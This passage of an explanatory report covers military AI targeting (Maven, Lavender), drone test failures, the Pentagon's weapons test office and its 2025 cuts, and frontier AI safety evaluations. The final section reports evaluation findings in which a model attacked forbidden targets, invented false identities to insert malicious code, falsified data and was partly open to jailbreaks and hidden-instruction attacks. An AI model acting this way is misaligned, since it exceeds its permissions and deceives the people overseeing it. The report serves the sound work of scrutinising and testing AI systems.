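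A system that is worse than a soldier at recognising a tank can still be valuable, because it can search far more images. CSET reports that the corps believed about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, ten times as many as was possible before it.

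Both figures measure output, not how many of the targets were what the staff believed them to be. The Pentagon has not published an error rate for the war. At 1,000 targets a day, each percentage point of error adds ten wrong targets a day.

### Lavender's 90%

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The report, by the journalist Yuval Abraham, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers, according to the text republished by Progressive Hub. The two publications shared their material with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its systems were tools that help analysts cross-check intelligence.

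The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. According to a passage of the investigation reproduced on the website iSideWith, about 90% of the sample had a connection with Hamas, and the army then authorised sweeping use of the system.

The sampling method was sensible. The checkers looked only at people whom Lavender had marked, so the 90% directly estimates the share of marks that were right. Unlike the launcher program's 90%, it already takes the base rate into account. The sample of 300 people was also large enough that chance alone would usually move the result by no more than three or four percentage points.

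The greater uncertainty is how the checkers knew the right answer, because the published accounts do not establish what they consulted. If they used the same phone records and intelligence files as Lavender, an error in those files would have affected both Lavender's output and the check, much as the Navy's depth recorder had the same error as the torpedoes it was checking. The checkers also belonged to the organisation that wanted to use the system.

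A sample taken two weeks into a war may not describe the following months. Lavender gave each person a rating, and officers set the threshold for treating someone as a target. Lowering that threshold produces more targets but normally makes a larger share of them wrong. One officer told Abraham that the numbers kept changing because they depended on who counted as a Hamas operative. People also changed phones, and according to Common Dreams, an officer identified as B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a suspect had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man".

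The officers also said that little checking followed. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure that the person was male. This check can catch a woman whom Lavender has marked by mistake, but not the typical error that B. described, in which another man has the suspect's phone.

Lavender marked 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. If the 90% accuracy rate held for all of them, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list. The check measured whether a person was connected with Hamas, not who lived with them. But the army often bombed targets' homes at night, so it also needed to know who else was inside.

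The six officers' accounts are reasonably strong evidence of how the army worked, since all six had served in the war and their accounts were consistent. They are weaker evidence for the 90% figure, because nobody has published the sample or the checkers' instructions. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems. It also concludes that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

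### Drone trials under a deadline

In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described "immense technological and personnel challenges".

Reuters reported in August 2025 that a software fault had stalled a drone boat during a Navy test off California the previous month. Another drone boat then ran into its side, jumped over the deck and landed back in the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the two boats. A few weeks before the test, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Reuters had videos of the collision and relied on a dozen people familiar with the program, one of whom blamed both accidents on a mixture of software failures and human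 error.

The Navy and the two boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents. The Pentagon suspended a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris defended the product's safety.

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described problems at another company, Anduril. More than a dozen drone boats running its software had stopped responding during a Navy exercise in May, and sailors had warned that people could die. A test of its Anvil interceptor, which rams other drones, started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. The newspaper also reported that Ukraine's security service had stopped using the company's Altius attack drones in 2024 because they crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that such setbacks were typical of weapons development and not signs of fundamental flaws.

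Anduril's defence is partly right, since tests exist to find faults. The boats in the May exercise had apparently shut down as a safety measure, which is better than carrying on with faulty instructions, though a motionless boat is dangerous to other ships. The defence is weaker for Ukraine, where soldiers were using the drones in combat. The articles also list failures without giving the number of successful trials, so readers can't work out a failure rate. The companies could supply that number, but they did not include it in their replies.

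Some tests of learned systems have gone well. In April 2024 DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, announced that an AI program had flown a modified F-16 fighter in mock dogfights against a human pilot in 2023. The team had changed more than 100,000 lines of critical software over 21 flights, and the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence that a careful team can keep testing software while it changes. But the project's sponsors ran the test, and they would not reveal whether the AI or the human had won.

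The pressure for speed has since increased. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon must propose a commander by 7 January. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary laws. The milestones Vincent lists cover staff, legal powers and purchasing, but not testing.

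### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. American forces were using Maven to help choose targets that day, so people soon asked whether AI had contributed to the strike.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports that cite American officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven was reportedly running Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

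These statements do not necessarily contradict each other. If a target list still described a building as military after it had become a school, software that correctly retrieved the entry and sent it to a planner would have worked as intended. An accuracy test on labelled images would not have exposed the outdated entry. Palantir could then truthfully deny that its program had malfunctioned, while critics could still say that staff had relied on it too much if its speed left nobody enough time to check a recent photograph.

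Palantir's denial is also limited evidence. The best evidence would be the system's records of what it displayed, where the information came from and who approved the strike, but the public has not seen them. Palantir has a commercial interest in the answer, and the unnamed officials may have an interest in blaming a machine, or another office, for a decision made by people. Amodei's uncertainty suggests that even a company whose model was reportedly part of the system may not learn how the military used it.

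By 26 November, almost nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry. The delay alone is not evidence of a cover-up, since GAO took about a year to publish its explanation of the Patriot failure at Dhahran. But GAO could trace that failure to a clock and show the arithmetic. A similar explanation of Minab would require the Pentagon to disclose how old the intelligence was, what warnings the staff received and how long anyone spent checking the target.

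## The Pentagon's independent test office, 1983–2026

Congress created the Pentagon test office in 1983 so that somebody outside the armed services would tell lawmakers whether new weapons worked. For most of the next four decades, the office also told the public in an annual report.

The Senate approved the idea of an independent test office by 91 votes to 5. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross traced that vote to scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York gun (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The rifle is the better example. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the military rushed it to Vietnam with known jamming and ammunition faults, and soldiers and Marines died holding it. The Sergeant York had already done badly in early trials, but the operational test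 that ended it came almost two years after the law.

### What the law gave the director

Under the U.S. Code, the president appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent and without regard to party. A civilian director doesn't depend on the Army or Navy for promotion. The president can dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why.

The services must promptly send the director the results of all their operational tests. The director can send observers to any of these tests and to the preparations for it, and can see any Defense Department record that the job requires. In 2018 Congress extended this access to the data behind computer simulations used in tests. The director has the same rights at the Missile Defense Agency but weaker ones with contractors, because the law covers records "in the Department of Defense" and a company may keep some data to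 itself.

The director also decides how many copies of a major weapon the Pentagon must buy for operational testing, which helps prevent tests too small to reveal much. Full production has to wait for the director's report, but the Pentagon could avoid the wait by sending a weapon to the troops first. If it does, the U.S. Code requires the director to report to Congress as soon as practicable.

According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the director once reported to the defence secretary personally, without anyone else's review. Congress deleted that provision in 1993. A year later it added the present rule, which lets the director give the secretary an opinion without asking permission but no longer makes the secretary the director's immediate superior.

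The annual report goes to Congress and the secretary at the same time. The director must ask the services for comments and print them in an appendix, but can publish without them if they arrive late. This makes warnings less likely to be lost before they reach senior officials, as the Army's doubts about its own test criterion were in 1985.

The law does not let the office stop a weapon, as officials pointed out to CNN. The director can delay a test by refusing to approve the plan, and full production until the report is finished. But the report meets the legal requirement even if the director concludes that the weapon is useless. After that, the office's influence depends on who reads the report and whether they care.

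### What stayed with the services

The services' own agencies still run most operational tests, and the weapon's program pays for them. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Responsible Statecraft that the testers "ultimately answer to the service". He added that service leaders want weapons fielded quickly, partly because some hope to work for the manufacturers after they retire. Grazier is describing an incentive, which doesn't prove that any particular test was distorted, but the Army's evaluations of the Sergeant York show how such an incentive can skew a test without anyone falsifying data.

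The office also relied on the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that supplied analysts and managed the Pentagon's raw test data. This gave a small office expertise from outside the services, but it also meant the office could lose its data if somebody cancelled a contract.

Congress limited the director to advising on developmental testing. An examiner who has spent a year helping to repair a drone's software knows it well but has some reason to want it to pass, and the limit reduces that conflict of interest. It also means the office may discover a fault late, when repairs are expensive. GAO's 2025 study of testing policy, as Warren and Norcross summarise it, favoured involving testers early and testing in rapid cycles, and found that most Pentagon policies did not reflect this.

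The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* warns that one attempt to change the office would blur the distinction between the two kinds of testing, and that Congress might lose its unfiltered reports. Both concerns are reasonable. Independent testers can join a program early if they only observe and criticise, and someone else designs the repairs. That requires more testers than the present arrangement.

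### An uneven record

Some tests were still poor after the office was created. The office approved the Aquila drone's test plans even though the Army's criteria together set a very low standard. According to the Stimson Center, GAO reported in 1988 that tests had been compromised and that reports were incomplete and inaccurate. The Stimson Center blames directors who approved such work, and describes appointing a compliant director as one way to weaken the office.

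Winslow Wheeler, who worked on defence budgets for GAO and for senators of both parties, thinks the reports were most useful under Tom Christie and Mike Gilmore, directors during the Bush and Obama administrations. Readers could then tell which weapons were succeeding and failing. Wheeler told Responsible Statecraft that later reports had mostly lost this quality. This is one critic's judgement, but it is consistent with the law, which gives the director access and a deadline and lets the director decide how blunt to be.

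Congress has also added to the office's work. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says the office became responsible for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley troop carrier. In a live-fire test, testers shoot at a real vehicle or aircraft to see whether its crew would survive. The amendment history suggests the office took this on later, because Congress did not add live-fire testing to the director's listed duties until 1994.

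Two attempts to abolish or limit the office failed. Allies of the arms industry in Congress tried to eliminate it in the 1996 defence bill. A draft of the 2015 bill would have required the office to ensure that its activities did not "unnecessarily impede" schedules or raise costs. A program manager could then have called any demanding test unnecessary, and the office would have had to defend itself each time.

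The oldest complaint against the office is that it delays programs. GAO examined this complaint in 2015 and found that the office's oversight had not generally caused significant delays. People who blame the testers often mistake delays caused by a weapon's faults for delays caused by testing. If a test shows that a missile can't find its target in rain, engineers may need a year to repair a fault that was there before the test, but the schedule will show the delay starting with the test.

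GAO's finding is less helpful for the weapons the Pentagon now most wants to buy quickly, such as cheap drones. Four months matter little for a ship that takes ten years to build, but a great deal for a drone whose radio the enemy will learn to jam within a year.

### Earlier limits on what the public could read

The Pentagon first took the reports off its website after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Christie, the director at the time, later explained the thinking to the Center for Public Integrity as "why advertise that our weapons don't work", but favoured putting the reports back. By May 2026 the office's website again listed every annual report since 2000.

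Congress did not always reliably protect the report either. In 2016 it set the annual report to expire in January 2021. It later extended that to 2025 and then 2026, and removed the expiry date in December 2021.

In 2022 the office restricted public access further by issuing two versions of its report. According to Breaking Defense, the office moved many performance details from the public version to another, marked as controlled unclassified information, that only defence officials and lawmakers could read. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that hiding problems this way could endanger national security.

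The law at the time required an unclassified version whenever the director sent Congress a classified report, so officials could restrict a report as controlled unclassified information without triggering that rule. In December 2022 Congress amended the law to require that the director also send it a version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls" whenever the report is classified or controlled. Responsible Statecraft reports that the office gave up the controlled version after the public backlash. The amendment does not specify how much detail the open version must contain, so a director could comply with a few vague pages.

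### The order of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate work that the law did not require or that others already did. The order cut the civilian staff to 30 posts and ended all support from contractor staff. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year. Warren and Norcross put the cut to the office's budget at almost 80%.

The argument for a smaller office is serious. Each service already has its own agency for operational tests, and the law bars contractors from running them, so a second group of officials reviewing the same plans and data may add little. Over the years the office had also taken on programs that no law required it to oversee. An army that fields an adequate drone this year and improves it next year may lose fewer soldiers than one that waits for a thoroughly tested drone. Troops will find some faults faster than testers on any range can,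 and software developers can correct many of them within days. The office, which the Pentagon abbreviates as DOT&E, had itself accepted the need for speed, and its website carries the slogan "Weapons That Work — Faster".

GAO has given this argument some support. It reported in June 2026 that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's processes, and it has for years criticised the Pentagon's slow approach to testing.

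The claim of duplication is the weakest part of Hegseth's case for the cuts. The test office is not a redundant second reviewer, because it doesn't answer to the same general as the first. Its disagreement with the Army over the Sergeant York in 1985 helped stop another $3 billion of spending, which equals ten years of Hegseth's projected savings even before adjusting for inflation. One early case can't show that the office pays for itself every decade, but it does show that two reviews of the same data can reach different conclusions for good reasons.

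The Pentagon could have strengthened its case by publishing the review behind the order, which Hegseth called comprehensive. Warren and Norcross wrote that by May 2026 the Pentagon had given Congress no analysis to justify the cuts, although it had acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, took part.

Some critics suspected another motive, because Trump had announced plans for the Golden Dome missile defence a week earlier. The Pentagon told CNN that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, in a Military Times interview quoted by Defense News, called it "suspicious" to gut the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending. The timing is the only public evidence for this suspicion. Later hiring is slight evidence against it, since the office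 restored more posts for space and strategic weapons than for any other area.

### How many people and how many programs

Reports give different figures for the office's size before the cut. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, drawing on GAO's audit, gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. GAO's list of posts by area, shown in the table, adds up to 89.

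| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The missing 37 posts may be administrative ones, which GAO includes in its larger total. Both counts reach 30 after the cut, so the cut eliminated all 37. Some early press reports gave a staff of 94, which is hard to reconcile with 106 filled civilian posts. That figure probably came from an older count or one that left out some of the same people.

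The cut was 76% measured against the 126 authorised posts, 72% against the 106 employees, or 66% against the 89 posts in the table. Warren and Norcross put it at approximately 74%. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorised civilian posts, so the figure of 30 is out of date. None of these figures includes military staff.

The office regained four of the five cyber posts it had lost, but only one of 15 in land warfare, where staff would evaluate a successor to the Sergeant York.

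The office also monitors fewer weapons. GAO counted 265 programs on its oversight list in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. The list had held between 237 and 266 in each of the previous four years, so this was a sharp break. (Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's table shows that it was the number afterwards.)

Officials said about 90 programs were removed from oversight because the Pentagon had cancelled some and merged others, and because the office had decided that some no longer needed it. The drop in the number of programs overstates the loss of oversight, since the cancelled weapons no longer need testing and the office may still oversee the merged programs. The important cases are the weapons that continued after oversight stopped.

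The office seems to have stopped overseeing the operational test of the Army's new XM7 rifle. According to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*, it now oversees only live-fire tests of the rifle and its ammunition. The rifle may be sound, but Congress created the office partly because the M16 failed when ordinary soldiers used it in Vietnam.

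Other published counts show a fall from 251 to 152. They come from oversight lists that the office issues at irregular intervals, while GAO's figures are for fiscal years, so the two sets may not match.

The office lost a larger share of its staff than of its programs. Based on GAO's larger staff total, it had about two programs for each authorised civilian post before the cut, almost six immediately after it and almost four by January 2026. These averages are rough because many of the posts do not involve assessing a weapon.

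### What GAO found in 2026

GAO audited the reorganisation from January to June 2026. Action officers, the staff who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had been assigned more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare, the jamming and protection of radio and radar signals, as one of the gaps in expertise. An officer who doesn't understand jamming can see that a drone succeeded in a test, but may not notice that the jammer was too weak.

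The action officers warned of a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented" shortcomings. Most weapons have faults when they enter service. If a tester has recorded that a drone loses its signal near power lines, its crew can avoid them instead of discovering the fault during a mission.

When contractor support ended, the office lost access to test data for about two months. The law still entitled the director to every record, but the Institute for Defense Analyses managed the database and its contract had stopped. The office also lost some of the secure rooms its staff need for work on classified programs. As a result, staff sometimes could not see secret test results that they had a legal right to see.

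The reorganisation also abolished the office's senior civilian deputy director positions. According to passages of the audit that Warren and Norcross quote, these deputies had put the office "on more equal standing" with the officers who ran weapon programs, and had kept its work going when administrations changed. More junior staff took over, and in the Pentagon's hierarchy they will find it harder to tell generals that their test plans are inadequate.

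Much of this evidence comes from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs and who had an interest in describing the office as overworked. The two months without data and the falling number of posts, however, do not depend on anyone's opinion. GAO found a greater risk of missed faults but did not identify a weapon that had failed because of the cuts. A year was too short for that, since weapons usually take much longer to reach the troops.

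The largest gap in oversight predates the cuts and involves the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that lets a program skip many of the usual steps. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that the office received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to watch more of these programs, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110.

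Action officers worried that the services might choose the fast route partly to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO reported this concern but didn't name a program that had done so. The law lets the director designate any acquisition program as major for oversight purposes, so the office could bring some of these programs under its full rules. But with 45 civilian posts, it would have to neglect other work to do so. GAO suggested that Congress consider explicitly requiring oversight of fast-track and classified programs. It also suggested that the Pentagon might need its own database of test results.

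### Twenty-five years of reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports, all unclassified, from its website. An unnamed defence official told Responsible Statecraft that the office had moved them to a secure network for "authorized personnel supporting the defense mission". Readers now need a Common Access Card, the Pentagon's identity card. Ordinary citizens do not have one, but some contractors' employees do, and they may be able to read the office's criticism of their own companies' weapons.

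The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts from the reports into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". The OECD's *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, says Amy Henninger led the removal.

The argument has some force. Suppose an enemy reads in one year's report that a ship's radar has trouble with small targets in rough seas, in the next that the Navy has postponed the repair, and in a third which ships carry the radar. Each fact may be harmless alone, but together they show which ships to attack and in what weather. The officials who cleared each report separately may never have considered the combination. Finding such connections in 25 years of reports used to take an analyst weeks, but an AI model can now do it in minutes. Small armed groups that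 could not afford analysts might benefit most.

The argument is much weaker as a reason for removing reports that have already been public for years. Any foreign intelligence service that wanted them could have saved copies, and a major power could always afford the analysts. The removal therefore inconvenienced students and congressional aides more than foreign spies. On 17 August, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that many of the files still opened for anyone who had the old address or used a search engine.

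The argument also has no obvious limit, because budget documents, congressional hearings and GAO audits contain scattered facts about weapons too, and AI can combine those just as easily. In July 2026 the Pentagon blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter, saying the report contained controlled unclassified information. But AI would also help an outsider check whether the Navy ever made the radar repair it had promised six years earlier.

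For future reports, the office could address the concern more precisely by running its own AI search on each draft together with the earlier reports, and withholding only the details that would reveal something dangerous when combined. It could still publish how many trials took place, whether the test was adequate and whether the weapon was effective. The office has not explained why this would be insufficient.

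The removal may also be illegal. POGO cites the 2022 amendment and another law that requires the Pentagon to post reports to Congress on a publicly accessible website. The amendment only guarantees Congress an open version, so the argument depends mainly on the second law. The Pentagon might reply that a duty to post a report doesn't require keeping it online for 25 years, but that would be a poor excuse for removing the 2025 report, which was legally due by the end of January 2026.

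POGO has collected the office's annual reports and oversight lists in a public archive. The reports were easy to gather because there is one for each year, but the lists appear irregularly, so nobody outside the Pentagon can be sure that the archive has them all.

### Congress's response

Congress had begun to resist before the reports disappeared. The defence law of December 2025 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. It also bars the Pentagon from closing or weakening seven testing programs until 30 September 2027, including the one that assesses weapons' resistance to cyberattack. The secretary can waive this protection by sending Congress a plan and waiting 30 days.

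The same law requires the office to assess the command network for defending the American homeland against missiles in its annual report. Since 2019 the office has also had to report every year on whether tests of the existing missile defences are adequate and realistic. Congress has thus asked the office for an independent opinion on important parts of Golden Dome, though it no longer trusts the Pentagon to fund the office.

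The law's effect so far is doubtful. The administration proposed cutting the office's budget by about two-thirds for fiscal year 2027. It can argue that the smaller sum is "sufficient", because the law names no amount.

In their letter of 12 August, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports. They also asked for answers to 26 questions by 26 August, including whether arms companies had helped choose the programs that the office stopped watching. Both are Democrats, and a letter from members of the minority party cannot compel an answer. The office's director, however, is legally required to provide information requested by Congress or any of its committees.

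The defence bill for 2027 offers a stronger remedy. In June, a House committee sent the full chamber its version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It has a section on deputy directors for the test office and another on a repository for test data, two areas where GAO identified weaknesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the Senate's leader moved on 24 June to begin debate on that chamber's version. POGO later described the bill as "almost done".

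The office's next annual report is due by 31 January 2027. The defence official who explained the removal to Responsible Statecraft did not say whether that report would be public.

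## Safety evaluations of frontier AI models

Safety evaluations check whether a frontier AI model has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves as intended and whether its safeguards hold. Outsiders who run these evaluations before a model's release usually need an invitation from the company that built it. A weapon's maker, by contrast, cannot keep the Pentagon test office out of an operational test, even though the office has few staff left.

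### From training to release

Developers do most of the testing themselves. They first test for dangerous abilities, such as whether the model could help a novice grow a virus. Many of these tests resemble exams with graded answers. Others give the model a real program and several hours to find a way to break into it. Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have not trained to refuse requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

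A model that can do harm may still be unlikely to do it. *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien's report from the research institute IAPS, separates tests of ability from tests of "propensity", how a model tends to behave. In a propensity test, the model gets an ordinary task and a chance to cheat, lie or exceed its permissions. Testers also attack the safeguards with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to make a model give help it should refuse.

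The developer then compares the results with the thresholds in its own safety policy. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" level. A model is Critical for hacking if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The company can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must add safeguards. The thresholds serve as success criteria, and the company that wants to sell the model writes them, runs most of the tests and decides whether to release it.

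Third-party evaluators, both nonprofits and companies, repeat part of this work or add their own tests. Two governments also have specialised testers, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which founded it as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. O'Brien argues that CAISI and the private evaluators lack the time and access they need for rigorous tests.

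### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released on 3 September, describes, for example, a biology test in which the model answered 322 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, about the level that the best fifth of experts reach, and Astra scored 56%. Astra exceeded the threshold in three of four such tests when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, a cautious rule that can only raise the score. OpenAI therefore treated Astra as High in biology.

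Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level, but these thresholds are less firm. OpenAI calls them preliminary, expects to change them, and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. There is no sign that it chose them to suit Astra's scores, but readers cannot tell how much danger a score just below a preliminary threshold represents.

OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model for hacking. Its experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without suggesting how. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they had Astra try that version too, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. OpenAI could have cited the faulty setup to discount the first result.

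The table shows what the outside testers did. GPT-5.6 Sol is OpenAI's previous top model. A "chain of thought" is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

| Tester | Subject | Access and time | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, a security company | Hacking | Isolated test systems; time not stated | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, Sol 34; no success against fully hardened targets |
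| SecureBio, a nonprofit | Biology | Versions with and without safeguards; time not stated | With safeguards, Astra refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, Sol 66% |
| UK AISI | Behaviour and ease of monitoring | "Limited" time; some planned tests not completed | Astra attacked forbidden targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Three days, two of them with the chain of thought | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, Sol in 36 of 100 |
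| Gray Swan, a security company | Malicious instructions hidden in documents and web pages | 1,810 known attacks | 8.5% succeeded within 15 attempts, against 27% for Sol |
| Four unnamed organisations | Jailbreaks | Feedback on which safeguard had blocked an attempt | None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

AISI's result shows the value of a second tester. OpenAI had given its models extremely hard hacking problems with an easier but forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55% of runs and Astra in none. AISI instead ran a simulated hacking exercise in which somebody seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. In some runs, Astra invented false identities to slip malicious code into other people's software. This happened in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Neither result is wrong, but a reader who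 saw only OpenAI's test would have overestimated Astra's restraint.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advised on release, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Both used a longer report that OpenAI has not published in full because parts of it might help attackers. OpenAI also published the system card, so most readers learned of the outside testers' findings through the company's summaries. The card included AISI's unflattering result and Apollo's warning that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra either way.

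OpenAI revised the card after the release. On 9 September it added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, and on 22 September it corrected some health scores because it had set up a test wrongly. Boeing and TRW took months to explain the limits of their 1997 sensor flight, and told only the office that supervised them. OpenAI made its revisions much faster and in public, though people who read the card on release day saw a less cautious version.

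### Access, time and permission to publish

METR, an American nonprofit, tested Sol in June 2026. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a version without safeguards and the raw chain of thought. Apollo had no access to Sol's chain of thought. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. When OpenAI required the same approval for a report on GPT-5 in 2025, METR noted that this requirement applied to none of the other reports on its website.

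METR's stated reason is that OpenAI had shared sensitive information. That is a fair reason for a legal check, much as the Pentagon checks GAO's reports for secrets, but a weaker reason to involve the communications staff, whose job includes protecting the company's image. Nothing published shows that they removed a finding, and METR disclosed the arrangement at the top of its report, so readers can take it into account.

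For evaluators of frontier AI models, depending on companies for access is a bigger problem than depending on them for money. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies let it use their models free of charge. A company that dislikes a report can choose not to invite the evaluator next time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

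Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some evaluators now get days instead of weeks to test a model. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Realistic tests are also expensive, as they were for the Mark 14 torpedo. One evaluator wanted to test models on serious unpublished software flaws, and found that one could cost $50,000 to $100,000 on a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also buy.

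Developers also keep changing the safeguards until shortly before release, so outsiders may test a version that the public never uses. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, but government testers at AISI could not run the tests they needed to verify the final configuration. OpenAI replied that its own external red-teaming had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious hacking jailbreak. This may well be true, but AISI could not confirm it.

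The same process worked better in the autumn. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received this later model on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. With the outer safeguards switched off, an early version rarely refused to help with a task about evading the screening of genetic material. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the public was probably never exposed to this weakness, but the update gave OpenAI a second layer of protection.

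SecureBio published its findings under its own name on 2 December, a day after AISI published its hacking tests of both Astra models. AISI explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it had switched off the hacking safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could make them do. Both accounts came out about two weeks after the release, too late to influence anyone's decision to start using the model. Readers can compare them with OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which was already available.

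### A hidden sponsor and a special model

The clearest cases of commercial distortion concern general ability, not safety. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems created by the research group Epoch AI. Earlier models had scored 2% or less. Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

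Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's funding earlier, and admitted that Epoch should have insisted on more openness. Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back for an independent check. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI explained that it had tuned this version for speed and everyday use. The earlier version had also used more computing power, on a somewhat different set of problems. These differences make the gap between the scores poor evidence of cheating. The harm was that for about a month people discussed OpenAI's score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

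The problem in the Meta case, also from April 2025, was Meta's choice of which version to test. On the website LMArena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place, but it had submitted an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later placed 32nd. Tests of the Mark 14 also used something different from the real weapon, because the practice heads weighed less than the real warheads.

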